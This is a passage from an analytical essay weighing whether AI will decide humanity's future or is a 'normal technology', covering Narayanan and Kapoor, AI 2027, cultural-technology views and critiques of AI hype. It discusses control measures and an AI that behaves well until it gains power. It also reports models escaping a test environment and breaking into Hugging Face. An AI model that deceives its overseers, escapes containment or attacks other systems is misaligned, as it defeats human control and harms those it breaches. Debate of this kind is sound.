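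He admits that these aims conflict. Taking more time over safety makes it harder to stay ahead of autocracies. Democracies may need drones and surveillance to defend themselves, and could then turn both on their own citizens. A government desperate to stop terrorists from making a plague could create a police state.

Amodei's claim that nobody can slow AI down is less secure than he makes it sound. If withholding chips can hold back a country as large as China for several years, governments evidently have some influence over the pace. Two rivals that could monitor each other's chips could, in principle, agree to limit their supply and slow down together. Amodei sees no way to enforce such an agreement, and he may be right, but that is a political judgement, not a fact about the technology. It matters because a company that expects somebody else to build powerful AI anyway has a reason to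 build it first.

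## The case that AI is a powerful but normal technology

A person can expect AI to change almost every job and still doubt that it will determine humanity's future. The best-known defence of this position is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They think both optimists and pessimists about AI mistakenly treat it as "akin to a separate species". They see it as a tool that people can and should stay in control of.

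### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the pair wrote that they would ideally have called the essay "AI as Technology", but feared that readers would miss the contrast with superintelligence. They argue that people, companies and laws largely determine how fast AI spreads and who gains from it, and they reject the idea that a technology determines its own effects.

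Narayanan and Kapoor describe today's AI as a tool. They predict that its largest effects will take decades to arrive and that people and organisations will stay in charge throughout. They recommend that governments treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies and avoid drastic measures designed to contain a superintelligence. The recommendation is partly a way to make the prediction come true, since people who insist on controlling AI are more likely to control it. This makes the prediction harder to test, because if a country dropped its safeguards and then lost control of its AI, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that it had ignored their advice.

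They also limit the claim in ways that readers often miss. They describe what they consider the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. That is a large omission for the question of who could seize power, since armies of loyal AIs are central to the argument about coups. They don't say what happens after AI becomes far more advanced than today. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

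Those who argue that AI is a normal technology deny that it will suddenly transform the world soon, but they leave open that it might shape the very long run. Someone could accept all their claims about the next thirty years and still expect AI to be decisive in the century after that.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new idea to a changed economy into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. In Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, the language model leads to an AI code editor, then to individuals making simple apps with it, and eventually to extreme personalisation. Most benefits and harms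 arrive in the later stages, so a sudden advance in a laboratory needn't cause sudden change elsewhere.

AI products develop slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and its losses harmed no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. That took more than twenty years, because nobody could let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads. Companies also hold a lot of knowledge that no employee has written down, so AI may have to learn it separately at each company.

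Hospitals, courts and insurers have reason to be slower still. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues had earlier listed about fifty uses of software that predicts what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as who will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A sepsis-warning tool from Epic, a medical-records company, shows why caution makes sense. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already spotted.

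Diffusion is often the slowest stage. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from installing electric power until they rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed hiring and training.

Narayanan and Kapoor are much less committed to a limit on invention. They mention shortages of computing power and AI researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas, which kept neural networks out of fashion for decades. But they say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

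Narayanan and Kapoor directly challenge Amodei's argument about farm workers, in which general AI would also be good at whatever new jobs appeared. They argue that once AI automates a task, the task becomes cheap and people move on to work that AI doesn't yet do. They expect much of that work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it has done it. AI might well become able to check its own work too, so their case for human jobs rests partly on people choosing to keep the checking for themselves.

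### Intelligence and power

Russell's gorilla problem and Ngo's "second species" argument are both based on the idea that greater intelligence leads to control of the future. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this. They doubt that different species can be placed on a single scale of intelligence, and they think the real concern is power, "the ability to modify one's environment". Humans today differ little biologically from humans before technology, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have far better tools and far more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think an advanced AI should be compared with people who also have AI, not with a person working alone.

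Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of losing control in two steps, in which greater capability gives AI more power and greater power leads to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting an AI to act as people intend even when it is powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they want to prevent greater capability from giving AI more power. For example, an AI could be better at finance than any banker and still have no authority to move money.

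Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much better than people at some of the tasks that matter most. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Fast calculation gives machines an enormous advantage in chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor think elections depend so much on chance that good forecasters are already close to the best anyone could do.

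Scott Alexander disputed this in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He had co-written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. As Narayanan and Kapoor quote him, he argued that evolution on the African savanna never selected humans to forecast as well as possible, so there is no particular reason to think they do. They replied that he had missed their point, which was that human ability depends on training, data and tools, and can keep improving as the tools improve.

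That correction is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to disprove. A human team that can use an AI as good as its opponent can copy the AI's answer and do no worse. The version worth testing is in the original essay, which gives the humans only simple automated tools. Even for that version, Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as overconfidence in forecasting or impatience in persuasion.

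The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* uses chess as a parallel. For some years after computers first beat the world champion, a strong player working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but eventually the human added almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about chess but expect the same to happen in few real-world tasks. Research mathematics may be one of them, given how many famous problems AI has now solved.

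A bigger difficulty is whether people will withhold power from AI when their competitors don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push humans out of decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to do nearly the opposite, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit.

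They acknowledge that social media went differently. When a car crashes, everyone knows whose car it was, but researchers can argue for years about whether a recommendation algorithm has damaged public debate. A gradual loss of human influence would be much more like the social media case, because no single company would cause it and it might take decades to notice. The Waymo example is therefore good evidence that markets can punish visible accidents, but weak evidence against the kind of handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

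### Control and speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor think most good methods of controlling AI lie between trusting it completely and having a human approve every action, the two extremes that discussions often dwell on. An operator can audit a system before using it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, and install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. Companies can also give each AI access only to what its task requires, as security engineers already do with staff and software, and design its actions to be reversible.

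Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures would also deal with misaligned AI, which acts against the intentions of its developer or user. In the standard thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. They doubt such a system would get that far, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work well. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, it would soon be taken out of service and fixed.

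This is a good reply to the fear of an absurdly literal AI. It is less convincing about an AI that behaves well only until it has power, because such an AI would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and they point out that developers can inspect an AI's internals, use other AIs to detect deception, and rely on safeguards outside the AI. Those measures help, but calling deception an engineering problem doesn't establish whether developers can detect it reliably.

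Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a similar kind of risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor consider nuclear war different because more observation wouldn't remove most of the uncertainty.

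The distinction is useful, but it doesn't make speculative risks small. If astronomers had expected no better measurements until 2031, a 2 percent chance of impact would have been a strong reason to start building something to deflect the asteroid. The right response to AI risk likewise depends on whether the evidence will arrive before the danger does. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to reduce the uncertainty by funding research into risks and monitoring how people use AI and how it fails.

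Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is normal, harms such as inequality, mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and concentrated power deserve more attention than an AI takeover. They consider these harms extremely serious but doubt that any would be existential. This concern brings them closest to people who think AI will be decisive. Davidson and colleagues worry about rulers who use obedient AI, and an obedient AI is a normal technology in the relevant sense. If AI can also help a regime last indefinitely, as Finnveden and colleagues argue, then normal AI could decide the long-term future. Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine how long a regime with AI might last.

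### Resilience instead of drastic intervention

Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to mean preparing in advance to limit harm, whatever its source. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people have powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on releasing model weights.

People who see AI as a normal technology prefer resilience to restrictions on models, and phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords, show why. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief, because the attacker puts the harmful plan together outside the model. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can still stop the attack, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Restrictions on models leave everyone relying on a single safeguard, which may fail all at once if somebody steals the weights or finds a cheaper way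 to train a model.

They sort resilience measures into four groups. The first three would help however AI turns out:

- protecting democracy in general, including a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the ability to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government;
- direct defences, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

The fourth group of measures, such as encouraging competition and open releases, helps if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. They admit that the conflict is unavoidable, because containing a superintelligence would require concentrating control over AI, while protecting people from one another usually requires spreading that control out.

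In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his answer, he agreed with them that AI's effects on jobs have so far looked ordinary, but thought its dangers did not look ordinary, because new capabilities can surprise even the developers.

Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), concedes that the limits that slow AI's economic effects do little to slow its misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company, train its staff or wait for a regulator. Safety from attacks depends on whether AI helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

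Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly hopeful about computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders have used these tools too, often with better access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, when teenagers could knock major websites offline, and that schools, hospitals and power grids now face real danger.

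They require strong justification for what they call extraordinary intervention. A measure is more extraordinary if it responds to harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. They cite encryption as a cautionary example. The American government once restricted its export to stop criminals from hiding their communications, but later had to relax the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

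Narayanan and Kapoor themselves raise the most damaging objection to resilience, which is that it requires many agencies, companies and local governments to act together. They describe the American record so far as underwhelming. Governments that can't manage this may turn to cruder restrictions because one official can impose them. Resilience may therefore not be the best policy for governments as they are, even if it would be best when carried out well.

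### If AI improves itself

The AI Futures Project considers nearly all of the arguments above secondary. Alexander and colleagues expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, in a loop that ends with systems so capable that today's estimates of what AI can't do become irrelevant. If they are right, the history of electric factories is of little use in predicting AI's effects, because electricity could not improve itself.

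Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI might invent a drug in a minute, but patients would still have to take it for months before anyone knew whether it was safe. One objection is that a sufficiently capable AI could find ways around some delays, perhaps by simulating parts of the trial. But it would have to be very capable to get around all of them. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

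In November 2025 they joined three of the people behind *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine Asterisk. The two sides still disagreed about the next decade. The *AI 2027* side thought superintelligence and even swarms of solar collectors around the sun were possible within ten years, while the normal technology side expected gradual economic growth. But they agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning AI with something like the full range of human abilities, and that strong AGI would not be normal if somebody built and deployed it in the near future.

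Although the two groups disagree about whether the world is about to change completely, they also agreed in the same statement that alignment remains unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that developers should be open about their work and submit to independent audits. They wanted governments to be able to track what AI companies are doing and to prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored.

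The agreement also makes "normal" conditional. The original essay now had to be read as a claim about what will happen before a certain kind of AI exists and how soon that AI might arrive, not as a denial that AI could ever be abnormal, which is how some people had read it. Narayanan kept the condition in his July 2026 keynote, defending the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He added that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

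### How the predictions looked by late 2026

The clearest support for the normal view comes from software, where AI is most capable and regulation is light. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide an engineer's job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. They cite a study of 100,000 GitHub developers in which AI agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases.

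Both figures can be true because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it takes a quarter of the time, AI makes it eight times faster, and nothing else changes. Each release then takes 0.75 + 0.25/8, or about 0.78, of the time it took before, so the team can produce about 28 percent more releases (1/0.78 ≈ 1.28). Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the gain would be only 33 percent.

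Coding plausibly takes a quarter of a developer's time, since estimates in the studies Narayanan and Kapoor cite range from 9 to 61 percent. Lines of code are a crude measure, though, because an agent may write ten lines where two would do.

By the same calculation, their conclusion would be overturned if AI sped up the rest of the job too. If AI halved the time that everything else takes, output would be about two and a half times what it was before AI, and if it did the whole job eight times faster, output would rise eightfold. Narayanan and Kapoor think the rest of the job will be hard to speed up, because once AI can make one kind of decision, companies start to compete on harder ones. They also say that people can choose to keep humans accountable. The first reason is a forecast about business, and the second depends on laws and customs that people could abandon.

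Narayanan and Kapoor also find little sign of mass layoffs caused by AI. New York State asks companies to tick a box if AI contributed to a large layoff. By late May 2026, one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But companies may have reasons not to tick the box, and firms that need fewer people can hire fewer, which wouldn't show up in layoff notices. Lee Vinsel, who writes about the history of technology, goes further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), where he finds people's adoption of AI so ordinary that it is boring.

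The unreliability of AI agents also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case. In a February 2026 paper described by the Berkman Klein Center, they and their colleagues proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An assistant that books the right flight nineteen times out of twenty does well on a test, but its errors would still frustrate travellers.

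Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about capabilities have held up less well over the past year. In April 2025 they wrote that AI's impact on real software engineering appeared to be modest, but by June 2026 they were describing agents that almost completely took over writing code. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to self-improving AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation, STABL, with measuring progress towards self-improvement as one of its main projects. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote, which suggests that AI can't yet do open-ended research. But they now consider the question urgent enough to test repeatedly.

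They had warned readers in 2025 not to revise the thesis whenever a new model impressed or disappointed them, since the thesis is about AI's effects rather than its abilities. That warning is fair for news about a chatbot but less fair for news about AI doing AI research, because they say a discontinuity there would make their framework fail.

Kapoor and colleagues also changed their emphasis on bottlenecks. They criticise people who note that drug trials take years but don't ask whether testing could be faster, or which rules stand in the way. This creates some tension with the original argument, in which slow institutions are one reason society will have time to adapt. Perhaps governments can speed up drug trials while keeping the checks on dangerous uses, but they would have to pick the right delays to remove.

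### AI as a cultural technology

Another argument for treating AI as normal is that large models, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, let people use information that others have gathered. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans made this argument in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in Science in March 2025. On this view, asking whether a language model is an intelligent agent is a bit like asking whether a library is one.

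Markets show how such a technology works. If a strike closes a copper mine, the price of copper rises, and a manufacturer on another continent uses less copper without hearing about the strike. The price summarises what thousands of people know but leaves out almost all the detail. Bureaucracies do something similar when they reduce a person's life to the boxes on a form. An introduction to Tim Sahay's interview *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (2026) summarises Farrell's view as the idea that AI gives a "lossy JPG" of a complex society, a comparison to image files that save space by discarding detail.

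In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell compares the cultural view with the other two. He describes *AI 2027* as a warning that superhuman AI may soon discard humanity, and the normal technology view as a prediction that AI will matter a great deal without transforming the human condition. The cultural view raises other questions, such as who controls the summary, whose knowledge it leaves out, and whether the people who produced the knowledge in it get anything in return.

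Comparing AI to a market also weakens the comparison with a rival species, because a market has no plan to replace the people who trade in it. But companies now build agents from these models and set them to work on long tasks. Unlike a price, an agent tries another route when the first one fails. Even if a model is a summary of human culture, that summary may contain enough about how people pursue goals for an agent built from it to pursue goals as well.

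New mathematical proofs by AI are a less serious problem for Farrell and colleagues' view than they may seem. Their view doesn't require that a cultural technology only repeat what people have already said, and markets also produce results that no participant knew in advance.

Even if Farrell and colleagues are right, AI could still be decisive. Print had no goals of its own, yet it helped the Reformation divide western Christianity, a division that has lasted five centuries. Europeans adapted to print through editors, publishers and eventually scientific journals. If AI is like print, the institutions people build around it may matter as much as the models.

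### Which inventions could anyone have steered?

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence: A Historical Perspective* (2022), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel considers what past technologies suggest about AI's long-run importance. He distinguishes general-purpose technologies from a much rarer group that supported the deepest changes in human life, such as the domestication of crops and the steam engine. He thinks AI will probably be a general-purpose technology and could belong to the rarer group.

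In a 2018 talk, *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?*, Garfinkel pointed out that a technology can be a very big deal without giving people at the time much influence over the distant future. A reformer in Britain in 1780 who foresaw the Industrial Revolution could have pushed for earlier factory laws, which would have spared many people terrible suffering. But it is hard to name anything the reformer could have done that would predictably still matter a thousand years later.

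Farming is an even clearer case, because people began to farm independently in several parts of the world, including the Middle East, China and Mesoamerica. If the first farmers in one valley had given up, others would have carried on elsewhere. In MacAskill's terms, farming had great significance and persistence, but any one group's decision to farm had very little contingency. Several companies in at least two countries are now building similar AI models with similar methods, so the arrival of advanced AI may also depend very little on any one group's decision.

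Nuclear weapons are nearly the reverse. They did little for productivity, but a few leaders could have used them to kill a large part of humanity, and on several occasions came close to doing so. Economic history would have been a poor guide to their long-run importance, which came from what people might have done with them in a particular crisis.

The choices that matter most for the distant future could lie in military AI and AI that can improve itself, the two areas Narayanan and Kapoor's argument covers least. This could be true even if they are entirely right that AI will spread like electricity, and even if its ordinary economic effects are as hard to steer as those of the steam engine.

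## The charge that the framing is hype or serves its promoters

Some critics think the dispute over whether AI is decisive or normal already gives the AI companies too much credit. They accuse people who call AI a species-level technology of advertising a product, spreading an ideology, and doing harm by distracting people from present injuries or encouraging a race with China. Only the advertising charge implies that the claim is false, since a true claim can have disreputable origins and bad effects.

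### False advertising

In *The AI Con* (2025), linguist Emily Bender and sociologist Alex Hanna call AI a con that enriches a few well-placed companies. They open with a US Senate meeting in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked his guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna think such numbers come from fantasy rather than data, and they call the language of p(doom) "a ruse". They say it makes a company's product look powerful enough to end the world and lets powerful people see themselves as heroes.

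The range of answers suggests that none of them was based on measurement. But it doesn't show that the true probability is close to zero, and not knowing how likely a catastrophe is isn't very reassuring.

In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender compared "doomers", who expect AI to kill everyone, with "boosters", who expect it to solve every problem. Both think AI is imminent and inevitable, so she regards them as holding the same position and differing only on the outcome. That description fits some company leaders, who hold both views, but not MIRI, which wants nobody to build smarter-than-human AI. Even if MIRI's warnings impress investors, it is hard to see a group that campaigns against a product as promoting it.

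Bender and Hanna have a better case against the word "AI". They list five kinds of automation that companies sell under that name: software for making decisions (such as setting bail), classifying, recommending, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images. The shared name may lead someone impressed by a chatbot to trust an unrelated program that decides who gets social benefits. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because a face-recognition search of 49 million photographs had matched his driving licence to footage of someone else's theft. Progress in writing computer code would be almost no evidence about whether police should rely on a program like that. So when people say that AI will decide the future, it is fair to ask which kind they mean. Mostly they mean agents built from the models that generate text.

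Bender also objects to "citations to the future", where a seller excuses a product's faults by promising that a later version won't have them. She points out that nobody sells cars this way. This is a good reason not to buy a bad product today, but it doesn't count against every claim about what AI will do later. Any argument about the long-term future has to refer to things that haven't happened yet, and climate scientists routinely make such arguments.

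Some of the promises have also come true since Bender and Hanna finished writing in late 2024. Bender describes a language model as a system that repeatedly predicts a likely next word. That is roughly how the models work, but it turned out to be a poor guide to what they could do. AI has now proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what the machine understood when it wrote it. Her view that the technology doesn't do what companies claim it does still fits many products, but it no longer fits mathematics or much of programming.

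The timing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings has made people suspicious. Within about two weeks in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, both companies published warnings that frontier AI was advancing faster than anyone could control it, released their most powerful models yet, and filed confidentially to go public. But The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) notes that OpenAI had been calling for an international AI authority since 2023, so it can't have invented the warning for the share sale. The Star also reports that Anthropic revised its safety guidelines in February 2026 so that one column lists what it refuses to do even if its rivals do it, and another lists what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't give up unilaterally. The second column doesn't restrict Anthropic unless its rivals agree, so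 it is weaker evidence of sincerity than the first.

The leaders of these companies could also be sincere but unreliable. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about the power of present techniques are more likely to work for a company that is trying to make them succeed. If he is right, we should expect AI companies to be full of people who think AI will be decisive, even if it won't be. Their agreement is then weak evidence that it will be.

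Events in the summer of 2026 are evidence against the claim that AI's danger is only marketing. OpenAI admitted that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. As Sebastian Mallaby recounted in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, Hugging Face confirmed the attack and said it had used a Chinese model to work out what had happened. Anthropic disclosed a similar failure, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI's admission was embarrassing and the victim confirmed it, so it is unlikely to have been a marketing ploy. The break-in is good evidence that the models are dangerous in computer security, but much weaker evidence that they will determine humanity's future.

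People inside the field have also complained of hype. On 30 June 2026, Konwinski's Laude Institute gathered AI researchers, chief executives and academics in San Francisco for a meeting called Open Frontier. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) listed "AGI is overhyped" among the meeting's lessons, though this was a reporter's summary and doesn't show how many attendees agreed. Heath also found overwhelming concern about the concentration of power in a few laboratories, and Konwinski told the audience that the frontier closes through a series of decisions by people like them. Someone can consistently think that AGI is overhyped and that decisions about AI matter a great deal.

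### Ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many people in these movements hope that technology will let humans, or their successors, transcend biology and spread through space. Gebru and Torres argue that this hope, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics, drives the attempt to build AGI.

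Torres thinks some of these people would welcome human extinction if machines replaced us. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) discusses a post from 5 October 2026 in which Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humans, though one sentence on social media is weak evidence of his considered view.

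The charge matters most when deciding what counts as losing humanity's potential. If digital successors count as part of humanity, a future in which they flourish and humans die out might be a success, but most people would consider it a catastrophe. Two people could therefore agree that AI will decide the long-term future and want opposite outcomes, and neither preference would make the forecast more or less accurate.

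The forecast also does not depend on these movements. In 1951, before most of the movements on the list existed, Turing said he expected machines to take control at some stage. Ngo's argument about a second species can be right or wrong whatever its readers think about colonising space.

The ideology could still distort the evidence if people who seem to agree independently have learned from each other. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research organisations that influenced the Biden administration's AI policy, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Ten reports from people who share a funder and have read the same work are weaker evidence than ten independent reports, though they may still be some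 evidence. Shared funding also doesn't guarantee agreement. Transformer published this criticism even though, as it discloses, the same foundation is its main funder.

A lecture abstract in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Dublin annual lectures* accuses longtermist philosophers of helping AI companies obscure social injustice and environmental damage by repeating that AGI is probably close and that trying to build it is morally the most important endeavour for humankind. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, calls AGI the argument to end all arguments. If a machine will soon cure cancer and fix the climate, a complaint about the electricity used by one data centre may sound petty. But a company that dismissed the complaint on those grounds would be arguing badly even if AGI were close, because it might still be possible to build the data centre somewhere better or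 power it more cleanly.

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying "extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people". This is hard to reconcile with the charge of false advertising. Companies routinely launch ordinary products without asking the public, and few people consider that tyrannical. The lack of consent is much more serious if the product could permanently change everyone's future. So a critic who thinks the species-level claim is mostly hype needs another basis for demanding consent, such as the harm AI already does.

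### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies to that editorial. Its title refers to the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. The principle is sensible, but it doesn't quite answer the editors. They could agree that an unlikely disaster deserves thought and still worry that it was drawing attention away from present harms such as wrongful arrests.

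*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the charge into two causal steps. Talk of extinction has to cause something, such as more investment in AI, and that effect has to reduce efforts to address present harms. Either step could fail. For example, the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, in which case the talk didn't cause the investment.

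Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes ordinary people care less about present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

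Participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated statements about AI's capability to cause each kind of outcome, the likelihood of the outcome within ten years, and its impact if it happened.

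The effects of the existential headlines were as follows. A positive number means that ratings went up.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
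| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if every effect were zero, about three of the 69 tests would give a P below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted figures account for this.

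Most of the effects on immediate harm are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and which Study 3 didn't reproduce. The unadjusted P of 0.45 in Study 3 implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95 percent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Study 3 was also not an exact repeat, because its participants rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated one from each category.

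If the companies have been running a fear campaign, it hasn't worked very well on the public. Participants in every group in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public in a lasting way, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

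We can't learn much about legislators or budgets from the experiments. A participant can rate two risks nine out of ten each, but a committee with ten days of hearings can't devote all ten to both. Reading a few headlines is also very different from years of meetings with lobbyists. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself was careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

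Critics who make the institutional charge mostly point to where money and effort have gone. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) says governments set up task forces for hypothetical systems while protections for workers fall behind. These facts show that long-term risks receive resources, but not that the resources would otherwise have gone to present harms. A foundation that worries about global catastrophes might otherwise have spent the money on preventing pandemics. Better evidence would be, for example, a regulator moving staff from discrimination cases to a frontier AI unit. Some legislators have tried to guard against such shifts. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that in 2024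 a committee of the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

### Race rhetoric

A claim that AI will decide the future can also frighten governments into racing to build it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and the government wanted to spread AI through the economy. They said the actual race was between American companies, which used fear of Chinese AGI to justify it.

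One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors on a later paper set out much of the evidence in *Transformer*. China's main plan for adopting AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would require. Its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.

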